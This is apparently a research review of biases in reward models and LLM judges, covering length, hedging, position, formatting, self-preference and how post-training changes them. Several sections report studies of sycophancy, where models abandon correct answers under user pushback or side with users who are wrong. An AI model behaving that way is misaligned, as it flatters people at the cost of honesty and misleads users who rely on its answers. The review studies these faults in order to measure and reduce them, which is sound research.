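Researchers tested whether the reward model makes the language model overconfident. They retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one, then used it for RLHF. The resulting language models had a smaller gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy than models from ordinary RLHF, and than models from a control run that used the same prompts with the original reward model. This is causal evidence that a reward model can pass its bias to the language model it trains.

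### What newer reward models show

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three of the recent models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which applies one training pipeline to different base models, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

The length test used school maths problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a version of the correct answer that another model had padded to about 477 words. An unbiased judge would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. In a second test, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In a third, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could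 otherwise get right.

| Reward model | Picks the short correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
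| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |

The length bias has reversed, though perhaps only for padded maths answers. The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of equal length, but it chose the padded answer 84% of the time. All four recent models penalised padding, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers overcorrecting for the earlier bias. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the same four models still tended to score longer answers higher, perhaps partly because those answers were better.

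The recent models are still biased against hedging. They lost more accuracy to this bias than the older model did, although the older model started with lower accuracy. Skywork's Llama model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time and still lost 27 points, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model is unbiased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five other reward models and reached the conclusion in its title.

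A reward model that scores one answer at a time can still have an order bias, because its score can depend on where the question lists an option. In one test where the question named the options in a sentence, Skywork's Llama model was 24 points more accurate on maths problems when the correct option was at one end of the list than at the other. On general-knowledge questions the difference was under two points. Fein and colleagues also found weak correlations, averaging about 0.1, between the reward and how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing.

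Newer reward models have improved most in how they handle style. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer when style varies, and its "Hard" score covers the cases where the better answer has the plainer style (*BiasReducer*, 2026). According to scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the older Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3% on these cases, about the same as guessing, and the one built on Gemma 2 27B scored 42.1%. The newer Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5%, and a version trained on 40 million pairs scored 93.5%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) emphasises the quality of its preference data over the size of the base model, and reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter one on most benchmarks.

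The base model still matters. On the same hard cases, the newer Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B scored 70.1%, 16 points below the Llama version of the same size. Two reward models with the same training can therefore differ in how much style sways them, as well as in their values. A developer who finds a bias in one can't assume that the preference data alone caused it, or that another reward model trained on the same data will have it to the same degree.

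### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Some of these biases are easy to remove from the score. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, and then removed that component before the final layer computed the score. The accuracy lost to hedging fell from an average of 22.6 points to about zero, with little effect on RewardBench 2 accuracy. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

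A reward score corrected for length can still cause problems in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used the Skywork-V2 Llama reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a penalty for each token. Under the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and this reward model already scores hedged answers lower.

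Developers could easily miss this kind of shift. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined an earlier correction for length, which reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three this preference was stronger than the original preference for longer or shorter answers. The second measurement is the relevant one because RLHF depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts it elsewhere, because training changes the answers the language model writes. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough information to tell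 which it had done.

In the runs without a length penalty, the language model's accuracy and stated confidence did not change, even though it was trained with the reward model that lost 27 points to hedging in Fein and colleagues' test. The language model had already been through post-training, which may have made it confident. Still, the result shows that a bias in a reward model need not produce a measurable change in a language model trained with it.

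## Do a model's biases shrink when it goes from base model to aligned model?

Some biases grow between the base model and the aligned model, some shrink, and some hardly change. Where researchers have tested the stages in between, instruction tuning often changes a bias more than preference training does. Most of these tests measure sycophancy or biases known from psychology, and only the work on self-preference has the models judge answers.

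Comparing a base model with its aligned version is also difficult because the base model often can't do the task. Depending on how researchers calculate the bias score, this can make the base model look more or less biased than it is.

### Self-preference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested whether post-training makes judges favour their own answers more. They used base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. In each comparison, two models answered 500 instructions from AlpacaEval, a common test set, and each model then judged both sets of answers. They averaged the results over both answer orders to cancel position bias.

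To allow for real differences in quality, they compared each judge with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the panel's verdicts gold judgments. Their measure is the DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = share of pairs where the judge prefers its own answer − share of pairs where the panel prefers that answer.

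For example, the post-trained Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of pairs, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so it shows no self-preference by this measure, even though it chose its own answers more often than Llama did (50.0%). The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74% of the 100 pairs they checked.

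When the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B judged each other's answers, the base version had a self-preference (DBG) score of 25.6 points and the post-trained version 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-trained models do not have more self-preference than base models, and that some self-preference exists before post-training.

But the size of that fall is misleading. If the panel prefers the post-trained model's answers in 90% of pairs, it prefers the base model's in 10%. A base model that can't tell the answers apart and picks at random will choose its own in 50%, so its DBG score is 40 points even though it doesn't favor its own work. The post-trained model can score at most 10 points, because it can't choose its own answers more than 100% of the time. The score therefore exaggerates self-preference in weak judges and can show only a little of it in strong ones.

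Their results on model size fit this explanation. When post-trained Qwen 2.5 models compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version only 2.1. The smallest model's answers were presumably worse almost every time, so random verdicts would have given it a score close to 50. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also attributes much of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. Correcting for the judge's ability reduced self-preference on MATH500, a set of maths problems, by 99% on average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 7 of 11 models still showed significant self-preference after the correction, so weak judgment does not explain all of it.

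Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations, using only instruction tuning. These models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba released. The paper also lists scores of 10.5 and 2.1 under the released versions' names, but these probably belong to the base models. If so, the developers' post-training reduced Llama's self-preference and increased Qwen's, while instruction tuning on the shared conversations reduced both.

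Style accounts for part of the effect. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style before the judges saw them. With an "attractive" style, the base Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, the post-trained Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The rewriting may also have fixed some of the weaker model's answers, which would lower its DBG score even if its preferences stayed the same.

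Training a model to reason before it answers has no consistent effect on its DBG score. Among three models built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the standard post-trained version scored 2.6 points, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 4.8, and QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, scored 0.6. QwQ's low score is hard to interpret because the panel already preferred its answers in 92.4% of pairs.

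### Biases known from psychology

Biases known from psychology experiments mostly grow after alignment. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested base models and their tuned versions for three of these biases.

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher average payoff. In one question, people choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In another, they choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Many people choose the $4,000 option in the first question but the $3,000 option in the second, even though the second only multiplies both chances by four.

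Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. The researchers compared verdicts on such arguments with those on arguments of the same form about invented objects. They also tested the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third product makes one of the other two more attractive.

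The score for each bias is the change in how often the model picks a target answer when the trigger is present. It ranges from −1 to 1, and positive values match the human bias.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci), base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003, with RLHF as well | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
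| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on these three measures, but results for the decoy effect were mixed. For example, when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, Flan-T5's score fell from 0.02 to −0.18, because it already chose that product almost every time without a decoy.

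Only the comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 is evidence about RLHF in particular. The certainty effect was much stronger in DaVinci-003, and belief bias was only slightly stronger. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how its models differed, so RLHF may not be the only cause.

Some of the increase may come from the tuned models being able to do the task at all. A model that calls every argument valid has a belief bias of zero, because it treats real and invented objects alike. The larger Flan-T5 model accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than the smaller one, but its bias score was lower because it also accepted many more invalid arguments about invented objects. In the GPT-3 series, belief bias rose along with accuracy.

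To check whether the base models scored low only because they misunderstood the format, the researchers gave them a few unrelated example questions with answers. Most scores stayed low, but the base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's score without examples. The base Mistral could therefore already produce the bias, but the prompt without examples had not revealed it.

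A model that cannot do the task therefore scores closer to zero on these measures but higher on DBG. This may be why post-training appears to strengthen psychological biases and weaken self-preference.

### Survey wording and the order of options

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that aligned models react less than base models to some changes of wording but more to typing errors. They compared base versions of Llama 2 at three sizes with the chat versions, which had both instruction tuning and RLHF. Each model answered opinion questions from Pew Research surveys 50 times in the original form and 50 times in an altered form. Some alterations, such as a leading question or a missing middle option, are known to sway people, while others, such as typos or scrambled letters inside words, are known not to.

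The chat models changed their answers less than the base models in response to most alterations that sway people. The clearest exception was removing or adding a middle option, which moved the chat models' answers by 20 to 26 percentage points and the base models' by at most 12. Spelling errors also affected the chat models more. In 23 of the 29 cases where these errors had a significant effect on both versions, the effect was larger in the chat version, and it was 81% larger on average.

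Bias shrank most on a test that replaces "allow" with "forbid". People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The base models scored −60, −55 and −42, far in the opposite direction from people. The chat models scored between −7 and 4, not significantly different from zero.

A preference for the letter "A" could produce these numbers. The score is the percentage of "B. No" answers to the original question minus the percentage of "A. Yes" answers to the "forbid" version. A model that picked "A" 80% of the time, whatever the question, would score 20 − 80 = −60. The base models may therefore have had a strong label preference, like the one Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-3, and post-training may have removed most of it. Instruction tuning alone may be enough to remove it, because Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 model that another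 developer tuned on instructions, scored 7.

Tjuatja and colleagues also reversed the order of the options, which is the closest of these comparisons to a test of position bias. The resulting shift was 25, 46 and 5 percentage points in the base models, and 10, 9 and less than 1 in the chat models. This suggests that post-training reduced sensitivity to order at every size. But the paper's formula makes it unclear which end of the list a positive score favours, and the models were answering opinion questions, not comparing two answers. Itzhak and colleagues' base GPT-3 had an even stronger order preference in the decoy test, choosing the last option almost every time.

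### Whether tuning creates a bias or brings it out

A bias that appears only after tuning may come from the tuning data, or the base model may already have been disposed to it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated these possibilities by swapping the tuning data of two models, a design called cross-tuning.

The researchers used T5 and OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Google had tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks, and the Allen Institute had tuned OLMo on Tulu 2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. The researchers tuned each base model on both data sets, using three random seeds for each combination. The seed changes the order of the examples and the initial values of the added weights. They measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models.

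They chose these two models because the original tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. On valid arguments, T5's belief bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The certainty effect rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and fell from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo. If the tuning data had determined the direction of these changes, swapping the data should have reversed them. Instead, most models built on OLMo stayed negative on both biases and most models built on T5 stayed positive, whichever data they received.

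The other biases follow a similar but weaker pattern. The researchers used each model's 32 scores to test whether models cluster more tightly by base model or by tuning data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for groups that overlap completely. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by tuning data and 0.014 at random. With more detailed scores, based on results from individual scenarios, the values were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006, and the grouping by tuning data was also statistically significant. The base model therefore matters more than the tuning data, but all these values are small, and much of the variation between models follows neither.

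This experiment is an intervention, so it is better evidence of a cause than a before-and-after comparison. But T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as pre-training text, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the difference. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and might limit how much tuning can change a model. However, versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned showed the same grouping by base model. All of these models had instruction tuning and none of the experiments varied preference data, so the results provide little evidence about RLHF itself.

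A base model's bias score may be a poor predictor of its bias after tuning. T5 and OLMo both scored near zero on belief bias before tuning but far apart afterwards, and the base model largely determined the direction of the change. Christian and colleagues found that reward models also inherit biases from their base models.

Some biases were near zero with one of the three seeds and much larger with another. Averaged over seeds, the scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Most other comparisons of base and finished models use a single version of each, so a small difference between the two may be due to chance in training.

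### When sycophancy appears

Researchers have followed sycophancy through training more closely than any other bias. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish the model from each stage of training. In the first, a user disputes a correct answer about maths or medicine with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second measures how often the model sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third measures how often the model, when asked for personal advice, validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable assumption.

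| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
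| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or indulges the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On opinions and advice, most of the increase had happened by the end of instruction tuning. The exception is OLMo 3 on opinions, which gained 11.7 points in its last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

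To look for the source of sycophancy, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal representations that corresponds to it, and measured how strongly the training data activated that direction. In two of the three models, instruction data and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples. In all three, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones, so the preference pairs did encourage sycophancy, though these measurements are all correlational.

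The results also don't rule out RLHF as a partial cause of the sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning. Stronger models wrote much of the instruction data, and those models had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy may come from that training, but the study can't measure how much.

Another study of the same OLMo 3 model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), found a larger role for preference training. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high afterwards. The two studies use different tests, which probably explains much of the conflict. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 already scored at least 60% before DPO, so its rate could not have doubled.

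The second study also varied the preference data, so its evidence of a cause is stronger. OLMo 3's preference pairs come from two sources. In the first, a GPT model chose the better answer. In the second, one model wrote the preferred answers and a different model wrote the rejected ones. Training on the first source alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full data set, while training on the second alone raised it more than the full data set did. The trained model's sycophancy depended on how much more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was than the one that wrote the rejected answers. DPO can therefore make a model sycophantic without any labels from human raters.

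### Two kinds of sycophancy

The rate at which a model changes its answers may not show why it changes them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured two quantities separately in 13 versions of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The lead is how far, in log-odds, the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question is ahead of a wrong one. The shift is how far that lead falls when the prompt includes a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The model adopts the suggested answer only if the shift is at least as large as the lead.

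If the lead is 1 and the shift is 2, the model adopts the user's suggestion. If training then raises the lead to 5, the same shift is too small to change the answer. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times larger, depending on the model and data set, without a matching gain in accuracy. As a result, finished models adopted the user's suggestion less often than their base models, even though the suggestion shifted them at least as much.

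The earlier calculation for position bias had the same pattern, with fewer reversed verdicts but an unchanged offset. Yao and colleagues' result shows that this pattern occurs in real training, at least for sycophancy.

Every base model tested already gave more weight to some sources than others. For example, a professor's claim shifted the answer more than an unreliable stranger's. The ranking of sources mostly survived post-training, although three of the five model families came to give credible sources and the user's own opinion much more weight. A sizeable part of a claim's effect came from merely mentioning an option. The statement "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B.

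The tendency to give way when a user objects develops differently. In the test, the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason and no alternative. Base models mostly kept their answers. Each finished model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. In Tülu 3 this behaviour was strongest after instruction tuning and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

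When the user's reply named a wrong answer, aligned models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched almost as often when their confidence had been high as when it had been low. Qwen 2.5 was the exception and kept most of its highest-confidence answers.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' first test, where base models gave up correct answers more often than the instruction-tuned versions did. But the rebuttals in that test offered arguments and citations for a wrong answer, so it measured how models respond to a claim as well as to disagreement. Yang and colleagues also had another model grade free-form text, in which base models are less coherent. Yao and colleagues avoided that problem by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly, but their method doesn't cover longer answers or models that reason before answering.

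The user's belief usually reaches an LLM judge as part of the text it has to assess, so the effect of a claim in the prompt is probably more relevant to judging than the effect of a later challenge. The effect of a claim in the prompt is present before any preference training. Post-training seems to make a judge less reliable when someone challenges its verdict in a later message.

### What preference pairs do to an existing preference

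The log-odds rule predicts that preference training leaves a bias unchanged if the reward is the same with or without it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide a controlled test, although on political opinions rather than judging. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. Among the models' answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 99% across the versions.

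Next, they trained each version further on new mixtures. DPO on an evenly balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, as the rule predicts. DPO brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. By contrast, a second round of instruction tuning on mixtures between 40% and 60% Democratic brought all 11 models back to an even split, however partisan they had been.

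Instruction tuning fits the model to the balanced examples, whereas DPO on balanced preference labels leaves the model's earlier log-odds unchanged. A developer who removes a bias from the preference data should therefore not expect DPO on that data to remove it from the model.

Preference training can also create new preferences. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used prompts in which a user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless request and a harmful one. The prompt stops just before the user reports the result. A neutral model should give heads and tails equal probability. Nguyen swapped the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so a general preference for "heads" or for the first task would cancel out.

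The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct showed almost no preference after pre-training or instruction tuning. After DPO, it gave clearly more probability to the result that led to the harmless request. OLMo 3 Think, a version trained to reason at length, also went through DPO but showed no such preference at any stage. The preference pairs for the Instruct model compare chat answers, while those for the Think model compare a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's. Nguyen suggests that the content of the pairs matters more than the use of DPO. This is plausible, but the two versions also differ in other training data, and nobody has retrained either with the other's pairs.

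The preference for harmless requests affected the model's predictions of what users write, even though the preference data covered only the assistant's replies. This preference is not a judge bias, and developers may welcome it. But for raters' preferences about chat answers to bias a judge's verdicts, the effects of training would have to spread beyond the training examples in a similar way.

A model's biases do not always shrink during alignment. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small OLMo 2 model at several stages of training on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. The overall rate was 59.1% after instruction tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% at the last checkpoint, so neither later stage changed it much.

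### The missing test for judges

No published study appears to measure position bias or verbosity bias in a judge at each stage of an ordinary training pipeline. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* compares training stages, but its training started from an instruction-tuned model and was designed to improve judging. The evidence on option order comes from survey questions and product choices, and none of the comparisons above tests whether preference training changes how much a judge favours longer answers.

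Such a study is feasible because the developers of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 have published the necessary checkpoints. Researchers could show each checkpoint pairs of equally good answers in both orders, swap the labels separately, and include padded copies of the same answers. They could test base models that don't follow instructions well by reading the probabilities of the two verdicts directly, as Yao and colleagues do.

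They would also need pairs with a known difference in quality, to distinguish a smaller position offset from better judgment. To isolate the effect of preference training, they would need to train the same instruction-tuned model on different preference datasets, with several seeds for each dataset.

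## Which biases remain in recent model judges?

Zheng and colleagues, whose 2023 tests are the usual starting point for measuring bias in LLM judges, found that answer order swayed all three judges they tested and padding swayed two. Some judges from 2025 are steadier than GPT-4 was, and some no longer favour padding. Formatting, which Zheng and colleagues did not test separately, had the largest effect in one recent comparison. Self-preference has become harder to find as researchers control for more of its possible causes, but judges still give work a higher score when told it is their own.

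All of this evidence comes from finished models, with no base model for comparison, so it can show that a bias is present after post-training but not whether post-training reduced, strengthened or created it. The studies do show that post-training has no uniform result, since some judges end up with opposite preferences.

The list of known biases has also grown. *Justice or Prejudice?* automated the tests with a framework called CALM. A model makes a change to an answer or prompt that should not affect the verdict, such as adding a fake citation, and the researchers count how often the verdict stays the same. Across 12 biases, advanced models did well overall but still showed significant biases on some tasks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* likewise found Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several biases. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases that nobody has listed yet by having a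 second model insert possible biases into the test data and checking which ones change the judge's verdicts.

### Position

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies of position bias, with 15 judges, about 40 models writing the answers and more than 150,000 evaluations. It measured separately whether a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt, whether the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places, and whether the reversals favour one position. Chance could not explain the position bias, which varied widely between judges and between tasks. The bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers, but only a little on the length of the answers or other parts of the prompt.

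In the offset model, a judge at temperature zero reverses its verdict only when the quality gap between two answers is smaller than the position offset b, which explains why close pairs reverse most. If b is 0.5 and the quality gaps in a benchmark follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, about 20% of verdicts reverse. If the answers are closer in quality and the standard deviation is 1, the same judge reverses 38%. A judge will therefore look more biased on a benchmark that compares similar models than on one that compares a strong model with a weak one.

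A later paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), concludes that position bias is now negligible, but its test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge only had to notice that the texts matched to pass. Soumik tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and scored each as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. No score exceeded 0.04. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also declared a tie whenever the answers were identical, yet they had strong position bias when the answers differed slightly.

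Soumik's other results suggest that order still matters. He also tested the judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. When he ran each pair in both orders and scored disagreements as ties, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0% and Llama's from 66.5% to 60.0%. A tie is never the right answer on LLMBar, so the losses must come from pairs that a judge got right in only one order. GPT-4o did this on at least one pair in nine. Some of these changes may be noise, although he ran the judges at a temperature of 0.1. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark by Bellibatlu in which eight of nine judges ended up always answering "A" on pairwise tasks.

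A better test of position bias uses answers that differ but are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected such pairs to study self-preference in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, but their data can also be used to measure position bias. Twenty models judged pairs written by other models, in both orders and at temperature zero. The researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and recorded how often the judge chose the target in both orders. Because the choice of target is arbitrary, a judge unaffected by order would choose it both times in about half the pairs, so doubling the published rate gives a rough estimate of how often the judge named the same winner in both orders.

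By this estimate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistent on 84% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 68% and Llama 3.3 70B on 54%. The 13 models that could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers ranged from 48% to 87%. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% in 2023, but those pairs may have been harder because the same model had written both answers. The best recent judges are probably more consistent than GPT-4 was, but some capable models still reverse their choice on about half of close pairs.

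### Formatting and length

To measure style bias, Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. He averaged the results over both orders, so position does not explain a preference for one version. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
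|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few human verdicts, the true human rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, so the judge at 73% may not favor markdown much more than people do, though the one at 97% clearly does.

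The length scores come from 50 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Three judges favoured the longer version. Claude's score of −0.12 amounts to a difference of six pairs, so its preference for short answers is uncertain. In a second test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. The judges can therefore recognise when a longer answer contains more information.

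In the length test, the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36, close to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama. The test with identical answers can't rule out this position bias. But Soumik also ran the judges with the answers in both orders, and this changed the length scores by no more than 0.16, so position explains at most part of Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for longer answers. The two Gemini judges might also favour text that a Gemini model wrote.

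Unlike Claude-v1 in 2023, Claude Sonnet 4 does not favour padding, although the two tests differ. The recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested have also shifted away from favouring padding, so developers may have corrected for length in both kinds of judge.

In *Auditing the Judge*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University looked for presentation effects without a preset list of them. They used cases where a judge and people disagreed to find features that might explain the difference. They then took cases where the judge and people agreed, rewrote the answers to change one feature, and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers started from 1,830 disagreements in five public data sets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict in 28.6% of cases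 on average across judges, and in 39.4% with GPT-4o. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6% of verdicts, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

GPT-4o therefore reacted strongly to lists and length here, although it was nearly neutral about markdown and length in Soumik's tests. The two measures differ because Soumik's score is a net preference, in which reversals in opposite directions cancel, whereas a reversal rate counts them all. Rewriting an answer can also change its content or flip a close verdict by chance, so the 39.4% may not all be due to list format. Isolating the effect of format would require subtracting the reversals caused by rewrites that leave the format alone.

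*Auditing the Judge* also defines bias as disagreement with people, so its results can show the bias a judge adds, but not whether the judge inherited any from people.

LLM judges can disagree sharply with people about fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories from models that reason at length before writing with stories from models that do not. People preferred the reasoning models' stories in 55.2% of pairs, while an LLM judge preferred them in 98.3%. The judge also gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and the score for engagement. The same pattern appeared between the two stories within a pair, though this does not show that shorter sentences caused the higher scores. The judging method had agreed strongly with people when it was introduced, so agreement on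 one generation of texts may not carry over to the next.

### Self-preference on answers of equal quality

To keep real differences in quality out of the measure, Yang and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. Each model then judged its own answers against equal answers from others. The self-preference score is

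share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of other models' pairs where it picks the designated answer in both orders.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%. The difference, +0.307, was the highest score of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs and had the lowest score, −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference.

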